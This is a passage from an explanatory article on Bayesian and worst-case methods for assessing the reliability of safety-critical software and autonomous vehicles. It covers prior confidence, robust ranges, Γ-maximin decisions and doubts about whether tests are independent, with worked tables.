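| 90% that each version meets the goal; 95% that A meets the claimed bound and B is no worse than A | 94.7% |

The last two statements differ, though an engineer might use them interchangeably in conversation. The last one already implies 95% confidence in B before either version has driven a mile, so A's record slightly lowers the worst case.

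In these models, favourable evidence can, oddly, lower confidence. With the second statement, confidence in B is 90% if the assessor ignores A's record, but one successful mile by A cuts it to 89.5%. This happens because the worst-case prior puts 5% probability on B being good and A failing on every mile, and A's success rules out that case. Salako and colleagues warn that choosing whichever form of belief gives the most favourable result would be unethical and dangerous.

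### One failure in a billion hours

The best-known ultra-high reliability target limits civil aircraft to 10^(−9) catastrophic failure conditions per hour. Littlewood and Strigini point out that this is not absurd, since a system that just met it would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. But a billion hours is about 114,000 years, and they concluded in 1993 that nobody could validate software to this level before it entered service. In the same year, Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA published a paper arguing that it is infeasible to quantify the reliability of life-critical software.

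The worst-case method also depends on strong prior confidence. Suppose the goal is 10^(−10) failures per hour and the claim is 10^(−9) with 95% confidence. An assessor whose prior confidence that the goal is met is θ = 0.9 needs 830 million failure-free hours. If the budget allows only 100,000 hours, more than eleven years on a single machine, the assessor needs a prior confidence of 94.9996%, because that much testing adds only 0.0004 of a percentage point.

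Even heavy use in service provides too little evidence. By 2013 the Airbus A320 family had made about 80 million flights averaging a little under two hours each, or about 150 million hours in total. If no critical failure had occurred in that time, the uniform prior would give a 95% bound of 2 × 10^(−8) per hour, which is twenty times the requirement.

Combining several kinds of evidence gives only limited help. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a good process record gives only a moderately strong prior, and that a feasible test improves it only slightly. They report that aviation certifiers set no numerical target for software errors and relied on good practice, and that UK nuclear guidelines did not allow assuming a failure probability below 0.0001 for safety-critical software. A plant that needs a lower failure probability has to achieve it with separate safety systems.

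### Does optimism return through θ?

A critic can object that the worst-case method only moves the optimism into the choice of θ. An engineer who wants a much shorter test can raise θ from 0.90 to 0.94, and few regulators could show that 0.94 is wrong.

Defenders reply that a single stated number is easier to challenge than a curve. A regulator can ask which past projects the 90% comes from and how many of them met their goals. A fitted curve like the contrast agent's also implies probabilities that the assessor never asserted, and a regulator would have to notice these before challenging them. Salako and colleagues add that stating only a few beliefs encourages assessors to keep to those the evidence supports.

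The reply works if someone can check the goal on earlier systems. Confirming with 95% classical confidence that one earlier protection system had a failure probability of at most 0.0001 takes about 30,000 demands without a failure, which is feasible. Confirming that one earlier vehicle was a hundred times safer than a human driver takes about 27 billion miles without a fatality. A regulator can question an assessor's 90% confidence in that goal, but no existing record of vehicles could confirm or refute it.

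There is little evidence on how well experts judge such numbers. Winkler and colleagues found it fairly easy to get estimates of an ordinary medical risk, but a risk of 0.15% with a long record is much easier to judge than a rate of one in ten billion. Littlewood and colleagues knew of no case in which anyone had put a number on the belief that a new system was no worse than the old one. In 2025 Salako and Muhammad still listed the best way to elicit partial priors as an open question. Without records of past judgements and their outcomes, nobody can tell whether assessors who say 90% are right 90% of the time.

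An assessor can at least show how much the requirement depends on the prior confidence θ. In the vehicle example, the required distance is 69 million miles if θ is 90%, 144 million if it is 80% and 194 million if it is 70%.

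## Should a safety claim rest on the worst case or on the best estimate?

An assessor who has settled on a prior confidence of 90% still has to choose the rest of the prior. The worst-case method uses the least favourable prior consistent with that 90%. The alternative is to choose the rest using the assessor's best judgement.

Zhao and colleagues argue for the worst case. When a test produces few or no failures, the result is very sensitive to the details of the prior. An assessor can justify only a few of those details, so specifying a complete prior distribution adds assumptions that nobody has argued for. Optimistic errors also do more harm in safety decisions than pessimistic ones. A claim should therefore hold under every prior that fits what the assessor can justify.

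### How much can an assessor justify?

The bound clearly depends on the prior, since default priors gave bounds from 0.002% to 1.77% for the same 167 patients. Observing failures brings the default priors' results closer together, but not the worst case's. In Salako and Muhammad's comparison, the worst case still needed more than five times as many demands as the uniform prior after nine failures.

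Assessors can justify only a few details of a complete prior curve. Nobody could defend the first Beta curve's 49% chance that the contrast agent's risk is below one in a billion. But assessors usually know more than the two statements the method requires. For example, few would put all their doubt about the Sizewell B software at failure probabilities barely above 0.001, and they can state that too.

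Suppose the assessor who is 90% sure that the failure probability is at most 0.0001 also believes that at most half of the remaining 10% lies between 0.001 and 0.002. The number of failure-free demands needed for 95% confidence that the failure probability is at most 0.001 then falls from 830 to about 560. An assessor who spreads the 10% evenly on a logarithmic scale between 0.001 and 1 would need only 22. Software that fails slightly more than once in a thousand demands would pass a test of that length 98% of the time, so the figure of 22 depends almost entirely on the belief that software missing the 0.001 target usually misses it by a wide margin. The assessor should use that belief only if a record of how often earlier faulty products failed supports it.

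### Which errors cost more?

Approving bad software for a reactor's protection system risks a nuclear accident, which is clearly worse than the money and time lost by refusing good software. The difference is smaller for vehicles, where both errors lead to deaths.

If autonomous vehicles drove 1% of America's annual mileage at the goal of 1.09 × 10^(−10) deaths per mile, they would prevent about 320 deaths a year. If they were twice as dangerous as human drivers, they would add about 330. Refusing the good vehicle would therefore lead to about as many deaths as accepting the bad one. A regulator may still be more afraid of accepting a bad vehicle, because the public can see who approved it, but that is a judgement about blame and trust that the regulator ought to make openly.

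A confidence requirement already contains some caution. A regulator who accepts a system at 95% confidence and refuses it at 94% treats a wrong approval as 19 times as bad as a wrong refusal. If the 95% also comes from a worst-case prior, caution enters the decision twice.

### Candour and caution

Winkler and colleagues object to building caution into the inputs. They want the analyst to use all available information in the prior and to report the whole posterior, since different decisions need different features of it. In the newborn-screening case, a cautious bound on the false-alarm rate understated the child's risk. On this view, caution should enter when someone makes the decision and can weigh the consequences of each error.

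Much of this is compatible with the worst-case method. The method needs an honest θ, and an assessor who lowers θ to be safe is misusing the method. The assessor takes the minimum later, when using the stated beliefs to support a claim.

Salako and Muhammad link this step to a decision rule called Γ-maximin, where Γ is the set of possible priors. The rule finds the lowest expected benefit of each action across those priors, then chooses the action whose lowest benefit is highest. In their version, the value of accepting the software is the probability that it handles the next m demands correctly, and the value of rejecting it is a fixed number, the smallest such probability the regulator would tolerate. A regulator who considers delay a serious problem can lower that number without changing the beliefs about the software.

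The same rule can compare deaths. Suppose accepting a vehicle means its unknown death rate, and rejecting it means the human rate b. The rule accepts the vehicle once its worst-case expected death rate is no higher than b. After n miles without a death, that happens when

(b − ε)n × e^((b − ε)n) = (1 − θ)/(eθ)

where e is 2.718. The table compares this with the usual requirement for a goal a hundred times better than human drivers.

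| Condition for accepting the vehicle | Miles needed, θ = 0.9 | Miles needed, θ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case expected death rate no higher than the human rate | 3.6 million | 102 million |
| Worst-case confidence of 95% that the death rate is no higher than the human rate | 69 million | 476 million |

Both rows are worst cases over the same set of priors, so the large difference comes from what the regulator wants to guarantee. One weakness of the condition in the first row is that, after 3.6 million miles, the statements still allow a 3.8% chance that the vehicle kills people at 26 times the human rate. A regulator who finds that unacceptable, even when the expected number of deaths is no higher, has a reason to ask for the bound.

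Winkler and colleagues would fill the gaps in the prior with judgement, by fitting a curve. But in their contrast agent example, the curve added a two-thirds chance of a risk below one in a million. An analyst who reports the 0.11% bound without saying where that chance came from does not meet Winkler and colleagues' own standard of candour. The fitted curve is the better choice when an assessor really holds a view about the whole range, because the worst case discards that information.

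### A prior that changes with the evidence

Salako and Muhammad accept that the worst-case prior does not represent anyone's belief. A harder objection to answer is that this prior changes as the test goes on. Updating a single prior gives probabilities that are consistent with one another, which the worst-case method does not guarantee.

For the assessor who is 90% sure that q is at most 0.0005, before any testing the worst-case chance of passing 50 demands is 87.8%. If the software passes them, the worst-case chance of passing the next 50 is 95.0%. Multiplying these gives 83.4% for passing all 100, but the worst-case chance calculated directly is 85.6%. The two results differ because no single prior could produce all three worst cases (87.8%, 95.0% and 85.6%).

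Bayes' rule updates every prior in the set, and the method reports only the lowest result at each stage. The three figures are therefore lower limits, which need not multiply as ordinary probabilities do. Here the product errs on the side of caution. An engineer should not use worst-case figures as ordinary probabilities in a larger risk calculation, because the pessimism accumulates with each multiplication.

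Salako and Muhammad describe the method's conservatism as "relative, not absolute". It depends on the claim, the observations, the beliefs the assessor can justify and the statistical model of the test. A regulator therefore learns little from the word "conservative" on a report unless the report also states the claim and the model.

### The cost of refusing good software

Worst-case tests are longer, so even good software is more likely to fail during one. For example, the claim that needed 4,602 clean demands under the uniform prior needed 46,861 in one of Salako and Muhammad's worst cases. Software with q = 0.00001, about twenty times better than that claim requires, has a 4.5% chance of failing at least once in the shorter test and a 37% chance in the longer one.

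Zhao and colleagues argue that the method is useful even when it fails to support a claim, because engineers can see the gap between the evidence and the claim and work out what evidence to produce next. That helps a developer who can obtain more evidence, for example by verifying a simple safety monitor. It does little for one who has good software but no practical way to show it. A regulator can reduce the testing needed by asking for further statements about the prior before the test, as in the example where one such statement cut the test from 830 demands to 560.

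### Reporting a range

An analyst can instead report both ends of the range, as in robust Bayesian analysis. Similarly, in the theory of imprecise probability, an assessor gives a lower and an upper probability rather than a single one.

*A Robust Bayesian Approach to Modelling Epistemic Uncertainty in Common-Cause Failure Models* (Troffaes, Walter and Kelly, 2013) considers equipment with several identical components, where one cause can disable more than one of them. In its example, which has four components, 35 of the 36 recorded failures disabled a single component, one disabled two, and none disabled three or four. The analyst needs the fraction of failures that disable all four, and expects it to be 0.005.

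The analysis uses Dirichlet priors, which extend the Beta family to more than two outcomes. The result depends on the learning parameter, s, which is the number of imaginary failures the prior counts for. With a prior mean of 0.005, the posterior mean for a four-component failure is 0.005s/(36 + s).

| Prior | Estimated share of failures that disable all four components |
|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.025 |
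| Prior mean of 0.005, s = 10 | 0.00109 |
| Prior mean of 0.005, s = 1 | 0.00014 |

Troffaes and colleagues use a range of values for s instead of a single one. The upper limit is the number of single-component failures that the analyst judges it would take to halve the upper probability of a multiple failure, here 10. The lower limit is the number of multiple failures it would take to halve the lower probability of a single-component failure, here 1. They then report a probability range of 0.00014 to 0.00109. Its upper end is far below the uniform prior's 0.025, so here too the cautious end of a set of informed priors is less pessimistic than a default prior.

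The top of the range is eight times the bottom, which shows that the data provide little information. Another example from the same source uses invented but realistic figures for two power lines, with three double failures in 12 years. The expected rate of double failures lies between 0.19 and 0.24 a year, so the choice of prior hardly matters.

The width of a range of estimates depends on which priors are allowed. Troffaes and colleagues allow only Dirichlet priors, which excludes an analyst who is certain that the fraction is exactly 0.005. That analyst's prior has the same mean, but their estimate would stay at 0.005 after seeing the data, nearly five times the top of the reported range. A decision-maker also needs a rule for acting on a range. If the rule is to use the unfavourable end, the decision is the same as under the worst-case method, although the range also shows how much the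 answer might change with further evidence about the prior.

### One prior and a sensitivity check

Most analysts would find it simpler to report one prior and then vary it. When Winkler and colleagues varied the prior for the contrast agent, the 95% bound stayed at or below 0.4%.

The sensitivity check used only Beta priors, so it missed the least favourable shape. That is the three-point prior described earlier, which satisfies both of the assessor's statements and gives a bound of 0.75%. A sensitivity check can show that a result is fragile, but it cannot show that a result is robust unless the analyst has tried the shapes that raise the bound the most. The worst-case theorems find those shapes. An analyst can use the theorems only for this check, reporting the best estimate as the main result and the worst case beside it.

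### Doubt about independence

Every bound so far assumes that the trials are independent. Even a method that allows only justified beliefs into the prior has therefore, in effect, given independence a probability of 100%.

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, replace this certainty with a stated doubt. They use a model that Jerome Klotz published in 1973, which has two unknowns. One is q, and the other is λ, the chance that a failure is followed immediately by another. If λ equals q, the trials are independent. If λ is higher than q, failures come in clusters, and so do successes. If it is lower, failures and successes tend to alternate. The chance of passing n demands in a row is

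(1 − q) × [1 − (1 − λ)q/(1 − q)]^(n−1)

When λ = q, this reduces to (1 − q)^n. When λ = 1, it is 1 − q regardless of the test's length, because the software either passes every demand or fails every one. Software with q just above 0.0001 then has a 99.99% chance of passing the test.

In their examples, the assessor has a complete prior for q and gives a 5% probability to clustering and another 5% to alternation. As clean demands accumulate, worst-case confidence that q is at most 0.0001 at first stays close to the figure for independent tests, then peaks and falls towards zero. The doubt about clustering causes the fall. The doubt about alternation has no visible effect, because software whose failures alternated with successes would be unlikely to produce a long clean record.

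Their follow-up on possibly correlated tests needs only the goal and the prior confidence in it, so its formula can be applied to the Sizewell B example. With a probability δ that the outcomes cluster, and no doubt about alternation, the worst-case confidence after n clean demands is

θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ − δ)(1 − b)^n + δ(1 − b)]

provided that δ is no larger than 1 − θ. The table uses θ = 0.9, ε = 0.0001 and b = 0.001.

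| Clean demands | Confidence that q is at most 0.001, no doubt about independence | With 0.1% doubt | With 1% doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 830 | 95.0% | 94.9% | 94.4% |
| 4,602 | 99.8% | 99.7% | 98.1% |
| 10,000 | over 99.99% | 99.7% | 97.1% |
| 50,000 | over 99.99% | 85.9% | 37.8% |
| 100,000 | over 99.99% | 3.9% | 0.4% |

A small doubt about independence has very little effect on confidence after a short test. With 1% doubt, though, confidence peaks at about 98.1%, so no length of test can support a 99% claim. Confidence falls as the test continues because software at the goal should fail about ten times in 100,000 independent demands and has only one chance in 22,000 of not failing at all, while perfectly clustered software with q just above 0.001 would complete them without failure 99.9% of the time.

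Confidence falls because the worst-case prior places the 90% exactly at the goal. If an assessor instead puts the 90% on the software having no faults, confidence rises with every failure-free demand, because fault-free software passes any test. With 1% doubt, however, it never exceeds 98.9%.

Salako and Zhao also show how doubt about independence changes the bound. After 100,000 clean tests with a goal of 0.00001, the 99% bound is 0.000047 if the tests are certainly independent. They report that a prior doubt of 0.35% raises it to 0.1, more than 2,000 times higher. They also find that a few failures can increase confidence. Software whose outcomes were perfectly clustered could not fail and then pass, so a failure among many successes rules out perfect clustering. If the prior is strong enough, enough further successes can then bring confidence close to certainty. But if the failures are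 isolated and the assessor's doubt about clustering is at least θ, the worst-case confidence is zero however many successes follow.

### Tests that would pass anything

Clustering is one reason bad software can have a clean test record. Salako and Zhao give two others: the demands may have been unrepresentatively easy, or the program that checks each response may have missed failures. Either would affect the calculation in much the same way as perfect clustering, because the software would pass however long the test ran. The column for 1% doubt therefore also applies, almost exactly, to an assessor who sees a 1% chance that the software's failure probability is above 0.001 and the test could not have revealed it.

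That 1% is the chance that two things are both true. If the assessor instead thinks there is a 1% chance that the checker misses every failure, independent of the software's quality, a very long clean record brings confidence back to its pre-test level of 90%, because such a checker passes good and bad software alike. Confidence falls to zero only if the two problems are linked. For example, one misreading of the specification could cause both the software's fault and the checker's failure to notice it.

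More clean demands cannot settle this, so Salako and Zhao advise assessors to look for other evidence to rule such explanations out. If the checker is suspect, engineers can plant known faults in a copy of the software and count how many the test catches. If the simulated demands may be too easy, engineers can compare them with records from real operation. Clustering is harder to investigate. The Klotz model covers only a simple form of it, in which each outcome depends on the one before and the pattern never changes. An assessor who expects a software update or a change of season to break that pattern would need a more general model.
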